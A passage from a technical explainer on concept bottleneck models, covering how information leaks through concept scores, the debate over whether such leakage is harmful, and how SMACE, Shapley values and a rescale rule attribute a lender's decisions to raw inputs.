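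With a minimum leaf size of 30, Ragkousis and Parbhoo found two leaks that made little sense. In one, patients were more likely to live when the network was over 90% sure that their kidneys were severely impaired. They blame noisy labels for rules like this. Small leaves also make chance patterns more likely, so it would be sensible to check any such split on new patients before calling it a leak. The method can also miss leaks, because a subtree can use soft values only for concepts that the path has already tested.

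Makonnen and colleagues estimate the same quantity without a hard tree. They train one classifier to predict the final answer from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the soft scores together. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two classifiers' average log-losses. They tested the method on artificial data with 30 different levels of leakage. The estimates almost always fell as the true leakage fell, but their size depended on the type of classifier, and boosted forests were the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true value. The method therefore seems better for comparing leakage between two versions of a system than for measuring the exact amount in one.

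Debole and colleagues' measure is closer to the experiment with useless concepts. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train one classifier on the true values of the weakest concepts and another on the predicted scores for the same concepts, adding one concept at a time. If the predicted scores do much better, they must contain information that the true values don't. This suits a lender that suspects one score. If the fraud-risk score predicts repayment much better than the true record of fraud does, the score probably leaks.

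All these methods need the true values of the concepts. A lender that buys a score from another firm may not have them.

### A model with almost no leakage that ignored its concepts

Low leakage doesn't mean a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark whose data they fully control. Its images show cartoon robots of two made-up types, and a known rule determines the type from body parts such as feet and knees. They trained four kinds of concept bottleneck model on an incomplete list of concepts and measured leakage much as Parisini and colleagues did.

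| Model | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model shows by far the least leakage because it predicts the label directly from the image unless a person corrects one of its concepts. Without a correction, its concept scores play no part in the decision, so nothing leaked through them. These figures come from a single training run, but the low result is due to the model's design, not chance.

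The lender's tree doesn't have this problem, because its only inputs are the two scores. For a model whose inner workings are less clear, an auditor should first check that the output depends on the scores at all.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested whether models use the extra information in their scores. They replaced some of a model's scores with its own yes-or-no answers. If the model relied only on those answers, nothing should change. In one version of the benchmark, the concepts were labelled by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The simplest of the four models trained on these labels lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on the robots whose scores were replaced. It lost about as much, 14.7 points, when they used the true values instead. They conclude that it had relied on leakage. But some of the drop could have come from the test itself, which used unusually high or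 low scores to stand for "yes" or "no".

The standard model lost nothing in this test when trained on correct labels, even though its scores on the incomplete list leaked 0.052. Its top-level model had trained on true yes-or-no values, so it had never learned to use the extra information in the scores.

### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Researchers test concept bottleneck models most often on the bird photographs, but *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) casts doubt on what good results on them mean. The audit starts with the labels. A person had recorded which attributes each of the 11,788 photographs showed, but Koh and colleagues, and most researchers since, replaced those records with a majority vote for each species. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same values for all 112 attributes,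 including leg colour, even if a branch hides the legs.

The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of the attributes, so a network that predicted exactly what the annotators saw would get about 82% on the species-level labels. Published models get about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a network can do this only by recognising the species and predicting its typical attributes. This would reverse the order that the explanation implies, in which the attributes come first and the species follows from them.

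They then tested how well the attributes alone can identify a species. The best classifier they trained on the true attributes of each photograph got 37.5% right, while popular concept bottleneck models get over 70%. That gap is too large to ignore, although 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling. Only one person labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a network can detect shades of difference that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

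The formula for leakage can miss this gap completely, depending on how the concepts are labelled. With the species-level labels, each species has a unique list of attributes, so the true attributes determine the species and H(y | c) is 0. Leakage can't be larger than H(y | c), so it must also be 0, whatever the network does. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's finding that leakage shrinks as the list of bird attributes grows longer partly results from this limit.

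Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't help much here either. Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the species from a standard jointly trained model's scores. It was 69.0% accurate with unrounded scores and 68.5% with rounded ones. Eight yes-or-no scores can in principle distinguish 200 species, since 2⁸ is 256, and the model has 112. When they trained the model on the labels for each photograph instead, rounding lowered accuracy more, from 57.2% to 52.1%.

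One experiment tested where the information about species comes from by limiting how much of the photograph each score could use. When the network could use the whole image, a classifier identified 72% of species from the scores. This fell to 43%, not far above what the true attributes support, when each score had to come from one patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and to 16% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Most of the extra information therefore seems to come from outside the part of the bird that an attribute describes. However, the scores also became less accurate, falling from 95.8% with the whole image to 90.4% with the larger patches and 76.2% with the smaller ones, so small patches also remove evidence needed to recognise a shape or pattern.

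Training on the species as well as the attributes restored some of the information. With the larger patches, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 43% to 55%, while attribute accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Even a score that comes from one small patch can come from the wrong patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the patch behind each score was close to the part of the bird that the attribute describes. It was in 80% of cases for attributes of the head, but in only 18% for attributes of the body. The network was mostly using the head to predict the colour of wings and tails, because the head is a good guide to the species and the species determines every label. When they trained it on labels for each photograph instead, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body. A score can therefore be accurate but rest on the wrong evidence, and neither the accuracy of the attributes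 nor a measure of leakage would have revealed this.

They also blurred the part of the bird that an attribute describes and measured how the attribute's score changed. In a concept embedding model, which gives its top level a list of numbers for each concept as well as the score, the scores fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random part of the photograph had half that effect. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and comparing the scores before and after would have given little indication of why.

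## Whether hidden information in sub-scores is a defect

Most researchers who measure leakage want to remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that removing it is often a mistake, because a model whose named concepts leave something out may need the leaked information to be accurate.

The lender's leaky fraud score can be used to compare the two views. A split at 0.08 separated 50 honest homeowners, of whom 45 repaid, from 50 honest renters, of whom 25 did. If the lender ignored the repayment score and approved anyone with at least a 60% estimated chance of repaying, it would approve the homeowners (90%) and decline the renters (50%).

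### The case against leakage

The main argument has three steps:

1. An explanation should let its reader reconstruct the decision from the named scores.
2. If a score leaks, what its name says is not enough to reconstruct the decision.
3. So an explanation that relies on the name misleads its reader.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reached this conclusion early and called the resulting interpretation of the final prediction "misleading". A declined renter would get a letter with the reason "fraud risk above 0.08" and would reasonably think the lender suspected fraud, when the network had rated fraud unlikely.

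Anyone who has the renter's score and the tree can reconstruct the decision, since 0.12 is above 0.08, but they can't reconstruct it from what the score is supposed to mean. As Makonnen and colleagues explain, people can no longer read a leaky score as the probability that the concept is present. The first step is therefore better put this way: someone who knows the tree and the true facts behind the names should be able to predict the output. All 100 applicants are honest, so a reader who knows only that about them must predict the same decision for everyone and will be wrong about 50 of them.

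In a more extreme example, Almudévar and colleagues trained models to identify an object's shape in a picture, using concepts that covered other features of the scene. A standard concept bottleneck model got 99.9% right, but two models that passed on only yes-or-no concepts got 24.2%, so the concepts alone couldn't support the standard model's accuracy. As the researchers strengthened their penalty on information beyond the concepts, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 46.0% and then to 24.9%, although every model still predicted the concepts perfectly. They write that such a loss "should not be viewed negatively", because the predictions rely less on information outside the concepts.

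Critics also say that leakage spoils interventions, in which someone replaces a score with its true value and recomputes the output. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) write that training the top level on soft scores improves its predictions but harms people's ability to intervene. Correcting a score can erase any other information it contained. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests, correcting several concepts in a standard model sometimes increased its error.

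The remaining worry is shortcuts, patterns that predict the answer in the training data but may fail elsewhere. If house prices fall and homeowners start to default, the decisions from the lender's tree will get worse, and staff looking for the cause will see only "fraud risk".

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's defence starts from the claim that lists of named concepts are usually incomplete. A model will struggle to recognise reptiles if none of its concepts mentions scales. In symbols, a list of concepts c is complete for an answer y only if

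I(y; x | c) ≈ 0,

which means that once you know the true concepts, the raw input x tells you almost nothing more about the answer. Labelling concepts is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which ones will matter. Other AI models can supply concepts automatically, but systems that use those concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

When the list of named concepts is incomplete, a model that uses only those concepts loses some accuracy. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss on two sets of photographs, keeping 22 of 112 attributes for birds and 9 of 85 for other animals. The model it proposes adds 20 unnamed numbers to the named scores.

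| Model | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no scores only | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Named scores and 20 unnamed numbers | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true attributes | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The animal results support the argument well. A classifier given the nine true attributes identified only 76% of the animals, and the model with unnamed numbers was almost 16 points more accurate. The bird results are weaker evidence than they look, because the 22 true attributes identified 85% of the birds. The model with yes-or-no scores therefore lost more accuracy by predicting those attributes badly than by lacking the information they leave out.

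If a model uses only the named concepts, they fully account for its output, even when the output is wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a leak-free model's explanation is incomplete too, because the concepts don't determine the answer, but that is true only of the correct answer, not the model's. Even so, a partial explanation of an accurate model may be worth more than a full explanation of an inaccurate one, and experts often explain their own decisions only partially.

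The defence doesn't cover every leak. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Write ĉᵢ for the part of the model's representation that changes when someone corrects concept i, and r for everything that corrections leave alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c),

so r must hold all the relevant information that the concepts lack. The other, localisation, is

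I(y; ĉᵢ | r, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ),

where −i means all the other concepts. It requires that whatever concept i contributes to the answer is in the part that a correction replaces, and not also somewhere in r.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual training objective:

L_int = Σ L_Y(T(c, r(x)), y).

During training, the program replaces every named score with its true value, keeps the unnamed numbers r(x), and penalises the remaining error in the final output. The weight λ_int sets how much this penalty counts. The top-level model T has to learn to use true concepts when it gets them, and r(x) only needs to supply the information they lack. r(x) could still store a second copy of a concept, because the formula has no term that prevents it. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works, and that storing each concept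 in only one place is simpler.

In the main experiment, a model with 22 named bird attributes and 500 unnamed numbers got 73.3% of species right, compared with 47.6% for a leak-free model. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well (area under the curve of 0.937 and 0.939, respectively), and correcting the attributes helped the first model more. Without L_int, a model of the same design hardly responded to corrections.

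Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which five inputs had the largest weights in each top-level model for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of the five with the leak-free one. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model should not count as interpretable if the leak-free one does.

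One answer is that two models can give the concepts similar weights and still rely on them to different degrees. On at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model was right and the leak-free one was wrong, and the weights they share can't explain that difference. Many small weights on 500 unnamed numbers can add up to more than five large ones.

### What an intervention test can show

The evidence that leakage can be harmless comes mostly from intervention tests. Suppose the lender's original tree declines applicant D, who has a fraud risk of 0.40 and a repayment score of 0.80. An investigator confirms that D is honest, so staff replace the 0.40 with a value that stands for "no fraud", say 0.02. This value is often the 5th percentile of the network's scores. The tree now approves D. If D repaid their past loan, the correction fixed a mistake. The lender repeats this for many past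 applicants, correcting no scores, then one, then both, and checks whether accuracy rises.

Espinosa Zarlenga describes this as a test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly when it makes predictions. If correcting a concept score raises accuracy, that shows T responds usefully to true values. But the correction changes T's inputs, so the test doesn't show what decided the original output. A model like the energy-based one that Skirzyński and colleagues tested could pass even though it ignores its concept scores until someone corrects one.

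The usual bird data also make the test too easy. Because the labels describe the species and not the photograph, each correction adds information about the correct species. When Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 attributes, their model's accuracy rose from 68% to over 90%. But their linear classifier reached 85% using those attributes without the photographs.

### Correct corrections that make the answer worse

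In October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga and four other researchers published a less favourable result. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average loss after the corrections and R_∅ is the average loss before any. A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse. L_int concerns only the case in which someone corrects every concept. Real models can have hundreds of concepts, and users will probably check only a few.

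Verghese and colleagues prove that however close a model comes to benign leakage, the harm can still be unlimited. Their proof uses coin tosses, but the same arithmetic works for a fictional car insurer. A cracked windscreen adds $1,000 to a repair bill, and a damaged engine adds $3,000. Each kind of damage occurs half the time, independently of the other. The network has a named score for a cracked windscreen but none for engine damage. It also has one hidden number, which records whether its answer about the windscreen matches the true state of the engine. The top-level model combines this number with the windscreen score to work out the engine's state.

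Suppose both parts are damaged, but the network misses the crack:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Windscreen cracked? | No | Yes |
| Hidden number | Different | Different |
| Engine damaged, according to T | Yes | No |
| Estimated cost | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| True cost | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The correction is true, but it changes how T interprets the hidden number, and the error grows from $1,000 to $3,000. If the network is wrong about 10% of windscreens, the average squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9, with errors measured in thousands of dollars. In this example, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by 0.47 bits. If the network is wrong about only 1% of windscreens, the shortfall drops to 0.08 bits, but a more expensive engine can make the harm as large as before.

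The theorem shows that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections, but this weakens the defence less than it might seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that benign leakage alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because corrections also depend on how T works. Training with L_int would also discourage this particular arrangement, since the error after correction would be zero if the hidden number simply recorded engine damage.

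Verghese and colleagues tested L_int by training models on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes, using the labels for each photograph, and correcting the attributes in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 raised the average loss by 0.0198 without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections, probably because a partly corrected list creates combinations of named scores and hidden numbers that did not occur in T's training.

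They therefore added another penalty, L_mono, which takes random cases and partly corrected lists and averages

max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

This cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions.

The harm was common but small. A rise of 0.0054 in the loss means the probability given to the right species typically fell by about half a percent of its value, and Verghese and colleagues counted any rise above 0.00000001 as harmful. The change for a single photograph could be larger than this average. Correcting all 50 attributes also helped very little. Either the named attributes had little influence on the model's answers, or the labels for individual photographs were too noisy to help.

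These results support the critics' claim that leakage can make corrections unreliable, even after training with L_int. They also support the defence, because L_mono removed most of the harm without removing the unnamed numbers.

Marcou and colleagues try a different solution, which is to update the hidden numbers whenever someone corrects a named score. In the insurance example, this would mean changing "different" to "same" when the windscreen answer changes. Their model learns how the two kinds of number vary together and shifts the hidden ones by

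Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (c_corrected − c_predicted),

where Σ_cc describes how the named scores vary among themselves and Σ_rc how the hidden numbers vary with them. If a hidden number usually rises by 0.5 when a named score rises by 1, then correcting the score upwards by 2 raises the hidden number by 1. L_int was still necessary when there were many hidden numbers. With 500 of them and no L_int, correcting the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged.

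### Facts and purposes

The two sides now mostly agree on the facts. Whether leakage spoils an intervention depends on whether the correction overwrites the extra information and on how the builder trained the top-level model. Both sides also accept that removing leakage lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, although the bird experiments probably overstate how much of the loss comes from missing concepts.

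They still disagree about what an explanation is for. Almudévar and colleagues want each score to contain only the information its name describes, so that people can trust the name, and they don't count accuracy gained in other ways as a benefit. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks people won't use an inaccurate model, however good its explanations are, and values concepts as a way for experts to check and steer an accurate one.

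Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the claim that leakage makes models less interpretable is unfalsifiable until critics define "interpretable". But the premise about reconstructing decisions suggests a test. Researchers could give people only the true values of the named concepts, ask them to predict the model's output, and measure how often they are right. For the lender's 100 honest applicants, they would be right 50% of the time. Two models with equal scores on an intervention test could score very differently on this one.

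Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern about shortcuts but says it applies to neural networks in general. That is true, but the lender chose a tree partly so that staff could spot bad rules. A leak defeats that purpose because the shortcut appears in the tree under the name of a legitimate score.

### A split on the second decimal

Critics of leakage would tell the lender to round the fraud score to yes or no. All 100 honest applicants would then get the same 70% estimate, and the lender would approve all of them. It would lose money on 30 defaults instead of 5, but it would no longer turn away 25 renters who would have repaid.

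The defence that leakage is benign also fails for this tree. Benign leakage must remain harmless when a score is corrected, but here the same number contains both the fraud estimate and the information about home ownership. Suppose investigators confirm that all 100 applicants are honest, and staff replace every fraud score with 0. The tree now treats the renters like homeowners and gives everyone a 90% chance of repaying. It makes 70 correct decisions out of 100 before and after the correction, so an accuracy test would not reveal a problem. But the decision has changed for 50 people, and the average log-loss has risen from 0.73 to 1.10 bits. By Verghese and colleagues' definition, the correction was harmful.

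To satisfy Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions, the lender would have to move the extra information into a separate input. If that input had no name, a path might include the condition "other information below 0.40", which wouldn't mislead the renter but would explain very little. Here the lender knows the extra information is home ownership, so it can add that as a named input and let the tree split on it directly.

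Adding home ownership to the tree's inputs would also help show whether the second decimal was a leak or a fair estimate of renters' fraud risk. If the split at 0.08 then no longer improves predictions, its value for predicting repayment came from home ownership.

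## Tracing a recommendation back to the raw inputs

The lender could test for home ownership because someone already suspected it. Usually nobody knows in advance which facts in a file affected a score. To find out what produced applicant A's repayment score of 0.58, the lender has to extend the explanation from the tree into the networks.

Many attribution methods need a baseline, which is another case to compare with. Take B, whom the lender approved, as the baseline for A. Suppose their files differ in three ways, and the lender has worked out how much each difference moves a network's score:

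| Raw input | Score | Effect of having A's value, not B's |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Repayment | −0.30 |
| Account age | Repayment | +0.08 |
| Address changes | Fraud risk | −0.10 |

The first two effects add up to −0.22, the gap between B's repayment score of 0.80 and A's 0.58. A has missed more payments than B but has an older account. A has also moved house less often, which lowers the fraud risk from 0.20 to 0.10. Two published methods carry these effects through the tree to the decision, and they give different answers about A.

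### Shapley values

Both methods draw on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. To apply it to a prediction, we start with B's values, switch them to A's one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. The change from switching an input can depend on the order of the switches, so the input's Shapley value is its average change over all orders.

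Approval counts as 1 and a decline as 0. If the lender switches B's fraud risk to A's first, the output stays at 1, and switching the repayment score then lowers it to 0. If the lender switches the repayment score first, the output falls to 0, and switching the fraud risk then changes nothing. The repayment score therefore gets −1 and the fraud risk gets 0.

In general, for n inputs,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

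where v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have A's values and the others have B's. The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Shapley values follow a rule called efficiency, which is that they add up to the whole change in output:

Σ φᵢ = v(all inputs) − v(no inputs).

This holds because every order starts at B's output and ends at A's, so its steps add up to the difference between them, and averaging over orders leaves that total unchanged. As Chen and colleagues note, the Shapley value is the only rule that combines efficiency with two other properties: an input that never changes the output gets zero credit, and an input that always adds at least as much in one model as in another gets at least as much credit in the first model. A forest's Shapley values are the sum or average of its trees'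 values, so the calculation also works for a forest of 500 trees.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation. The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so a system with 22 raw inputs has about 4.2 million combinations for every baseline. In practice, people often use SHAP, a tool that can estimate the values from a sample.

### SMACE, step by step

SMACE, the method that Lopardo and colleagues designed, uses the top-level rule's known thresholds but treats each model beneath it as a black box.

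1. **Explain each network.** By default, SMACE uses a general-purpose version of SHAP to find the contribution φⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ of input j to network m. It then drops the signs and converts the contributions to shares: φ̂ⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ = |φⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾| / Σᵢ |φᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾|. Without this step, a model that predicts a customer's value in thousands of euros would swamp one that predicts a probability.
2. **Explain the rule.** SMACE puts every number that the rule tests on a scale from 0 to 1 and measures its distance d from the threshold. The result is r = 1 − d if the number meets its condition and r = d − 1 if it does not.
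3. **Combine the two.** The total for raw input j is eⱼ = rⱼ + Σ_m r_m φ̂ⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾. The first term is for conditions on the raw input itself, such as a minimum age. The lender's tree has none, so rⱼ is 0 here.

The rule to explain is the one for approval. Assume that both scores already run from 0 to 1. A's repayment score misses its threshold by 0.02, so r = 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. A's fraud risk passes by 0.20, so r = 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Missed payments have a share of 0.30/0.38 = 0.79 in the repayment score, and account age has the other 0.21. Address changes have the whole of the fraud score. The totals are

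- missed payments: −0.98 × 0.79 = −0.77
- account age: −0.98 × 0.21 = −0.21
- address changes: 0.80 × 1 = +0.80.

A large r means that a score is close to its threshold, which is easy to misread. Someone with a repayment score of 0.05 would get r = −0.45, less than half the size of A's figure, despite being much further from getting a loan. Lopardo and colleagues designed r this way to highlight the inputs to which a decision is most sensitive. But r also jumps from nearly −1 to +1 as a score crosses its threshold.

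### The rescale rule

Chen and colleagues start from the other end. They first divide the change in the final output among the sub-scores, then divide each sub-score's part among the raw inputs behind it. If ψ_m is the credit that score m gets at the top level, raw input j gets

ψⱼ = Σ_m φⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ · ψ_m / [m(A) − m(B)].

This is called the generalized rescale rule because it extends a rule from DeepLIFT, which attributes a neural network's output one layer at a time. The generalized rule keeps the sign of each contribution.

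The top-level credits are −1 for the repayment score and 0 for the fraud risk. The repayment score changed by −0.22, so each point of change in it carries −1/−0.22 = 4.55 points of credit. This gives

- missed payments: −0.30 × 4.55 = −1.36
- account age: +0.08 × 4.55 = +0.36
- address changes: −0.10 × 0 = 0.

These add up to −1, the change from approval to decline. The inputs' credits always add up to the change in output. The inputs' effects on a score add up to m(A) − m(B), so dividing each effect by that amount gives fractions that add up to 1. The inputs behind a score therefore share exactly the credit that the score received, and the scores' credits add up to the change in output. The same argument works for longer chains of models. If A and B have the same score, the rule sets each fraction to 0. This doesn't affect the total, because a score that doesn't differ gets no credit at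 the top level.

### Three answers for one applicant

For comparison, the last column gives the exact Shapley values of the raw inputs, assuming the repayment network adds its two effects together.

| Raw input | SMACE | Rescale rule | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −0.77 | −1.36 | −1 |
| Account age | −0.21 | +0.36 | 0 |
| Address changes | +0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The attribution for account age changes sign because SMACE discards the direction of each network's attributions. It gives every input to the repayment network the sign of the repayment condition, which A failed. A would probably conclude that their account's age counted against them, although it raised the score by 0.08.

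The rescale rule's first figure, −1.36, is larger than 1 in size because missed payments lowered the score by 0.30, more than the total fall of 0.22. Account age raised the score by 0.08. The output can only go from 1 to 0, so no single change can move it by 1.36, and the −1.36 makes sense only together with the +0.36.

With B's missed payments, the repayment score is 0.80 or 0.88, depending on whose account age the lender uses, and the tree approves either way. With A's missed payments, the score is 0.50 or 0.58, and the tree declines either way. Account age never changes the decision, so its exact Shapley value is 0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule only approximates Shapley values unless every model in the chain is linear, and a tree's threshold is not linear.

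The approximation can get much worse when the two scores are close. Suppose the lender compares A with another approved applicant, whose repayment score is 0.61. Missed payments again account for −0.30, but account age now accounts for +0.27, leaving a difference of −0.03. The rescale rule then gives missed payments −10 and account age +9, which still add up to −1 but are very hard to interpret.

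With a tree this small, the lender doesn't need to combine the layers. It could tell A that missed payments lowered the repayment score by 0.30 compared with an approved applicant, that an older account raised it by 0.08, and that the result fell 0.02 short. This is clearer than any column in the table. A combined number is more useful when the top level is a large forest, or when one raw input affects several scores.

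### SMACE against LIME and SHAP

Lopardo and colleagues first compared SMACE with LIME and SHAP on a rule that applies directly to the input features, without any models. The rule requires x₁ to be at most 0.5, x₂ at least 0.6 and x₃ at least 0.2, and the example being explained fails the first two conditions.

| Input | Value | SMACE | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
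| x₂ | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| x₃ | 0.4 | +0.8 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

SHAP and LIME each give x₁ and x₂ equal values, although x₁ is much closer to its threshold. For SHAP, equal values are correct. The inputs in this test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the exact Shapley values against the average case are −0.087 for both. Failing either condition is enough to fail the rule, however narrowly, so the two failures get equal credit. The SMACE paper counts the equal values against both methods, but SMACE measures how close each input came to its threshold, which Shapley values don't measure.

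LIME was clearly wrong in the SMACE paper's second example. It gave x₃ a score of −0.20, even though x₃ sat exactly on its threshold and so met its condition. SMACE gave x₃ +1.00, and SHAP gave it +0.03.

A third example adds two linear models, m₁ = x₂ + 2x₃ and m₂ = 700x₁ − 500x₂ + 1000x₃. The rule now requires x₁ to be at most 0.5, x₂ at least 0.6, m₁ at least 1 and m₂ at most 600. For the same case as in the table, SMACE gives x₃ a contribution of −0.54, while SHAP gives it +0.02. Lopardo and colleagues consider the negative sign correct because x₃ helps push m₂ up to 770. The decision can change without moving x₃, though they write that every input with a negative contribution has to move first. If x₁ falls to 0.5 and x₂ rises to 0.6, then m₁ is 1.4 and m₂ is 450, so the case passes with x₃ still at 0.4. The original case also fails the condition on m₁. Raising x₃ would help meet that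 condition but make the one on m₂ harder to meet, and SMACE can't show this conflict because it discards the directions.

They then ran a more realistic test on three data sets, using 100 cases that failed each rule. For each method, they took the inputs with negative contributions, changed them at random 1,000 times, and counted how often the case then passed. SMACE did best on a rule for cancer treatment. It tied with SHAP on a rule for blocking suspicious payments, where most of the conditions applied to raw inputs. On a rule for offering discounts to phone customers, which used two models, the error bars of all three methods overlapped. The models were a logistic regression and boosted forests, so none of these tests involved a neural network.

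SMACE also has limits, which its designers acknowledge. The rule can test only numbers, each condition can involve only one of them, and no model can take another model's output as an input. SMACE did less well when many inputs were categories, such as payment method. Because it explains one list of conditions at a time, it suits a small tree better than a forest.

### Tracing inputs through a lending system

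The rescale rule can handle a forest at the top level, and Chen and colleagues tested it on the lending system described at the start. Their "fraud" model was a boosted forest with three inputs, such as the number of months since the applicant's oldest account was opened. The credit network had nine inputs, mostly about late payments. The bank's own model, another boosted forest, took the two scores and ten other inputs. Chen and colleagues had removed an outside risk score from the data because nobody could see how it worked.

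An explanation of the bank's model alone rated the fraud and credit scores as extremely important, which would tell an applicant very little. Tracing that importance back to the raw inputs showed that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the oldest account, with a long history counting in the applicant's favour. The credit score depended on how recently the applicant had last fallen behind on a payment.

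The second effect is odd because a low number of months since the last late payment helped applicants, when a recent late payment should be a bad sign. The reason may be that people with no late payments on record have a very low value in the data. The attribution can't confirm this, but it gives the bank a specific input to check. The name "fraud score" can also mislead, because Chen and colleagues trained that model to predict repayment risk, not fraud.

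To check the attributions, the researchers explained predictions for 1,000 applicants against 100 baseline applicants. They then replaced each applicant's five most important positive or negative inputs with baseline values and measured how far the output moved. The rescale rule did about as well as the best general-purpose methods, which treat the whole system as one black box, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It was also about ten times faster than LIME and much more accurate. The test shows that the rule finds inputs that matter and gets their direction right, but not that the exact attribution values are correct.

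Another test used a neural network whose internal features fed a boosted forest that recognised handwritten zeros. The rule matched the best general-purpose method and beat two others, in a fraction of the time.

The rule's biggest practical advantage is that the companies involved don't have to share their models. A general-purpose method needs to run the whole system, which is impossible if the bank, the fraud firm and the credit firm each keep their own model secret. With the rescale rule, they can work in turn:

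1. The bank explains its own model and finds how much credit each outside score gets.
2. It sends that number to the firm that produced the score.
3. The firm divides the number among its own inputs and sends the results back.

In A's case, the lender would send −1 to the firm behind the repayment score and get back −1.36 for missed payments and +0.36 for account age. This works only if the firms cooperate and use the same baseline applicants. Answering many such requests reveals something about how a firm's model works, so some firms might refuse.

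Chen and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee some properties that exact methods have, including implementation invariance, which means that two systems with identical outputs get identical attributions. In A's case, if the lender merged its tree and networks into one program and calculated exact Shapley values, account age would get 0 instead of +0.36, although every decision would stay the same. Chen and colleagues suggest using the method for debugging and finding leads, and say that exact methods or readable models may be better for high-stakes decisions. Lending decisions are high-stakes, but they argue that neither alternative is feasible when several firms own the models.

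### The choice of baseline

The attributions can change completely with a baseline other than B, the only one used so far. C and D both have a fraud risk of 0.40, but C's repayment score is 0.50 and D's is 0.80. The tree declines both.

| Baseline | Fraud risk | Repayment score |
|---|---|---|
| B (approved) | 0 | −1 |
| C (declined) | 0 | 0 |
| D (declined) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average of these attributions | +0.17 | −0.5 |

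All four rows are correct Shapley values for A's decline, but each is based on a different comparison. The comparison with C leaves nothing to explain, because both applicants were declined and no combination of their scores would have led to approval. In the comparison with D, A's lower fraud risk counts in A's favour.

Chen and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over many baselines, as in the last row. An earlier method averaged the baselines first and made one comparison. Comparing with the average of B, C and D, which has a fraud risk of 0.33 and a repayment score of 0.70, would give attributions of +0.5 and −0.5. The two methods agree for linear models but not for trees.

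Someone still has to choose the group of baselines. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a network predicted whether people would die within 15 years. When a 74-year-old man was compared with everyone in the data, his age and gender were among the most important inputs. When he was compared only with older men, gender no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Chen and colleagues recommend grouping baselines by traits that people can't change, such as age and gender, so that the explanation concentrates on traits they can change. A lender should be wary of this advice, because an explanation that compared A only with people of the same age could never show that the system had penalised A for their age.

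*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, so using zero, the mean or the median can change what an attribution means. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains credit refusals by comparing each person with real applicants who passed, much as A was compared with B, but says that the Shapley value gives no reason to prefer one set of passing applicants over another. It also divides the attribution among groups of related inputs, which brings back the problem of opaque scores on a smaller scale. If the revolving-credit group counts against someone, the group's score doesn't show whether the cause is a high balance or a low credit limit.

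### Disputes since 2025

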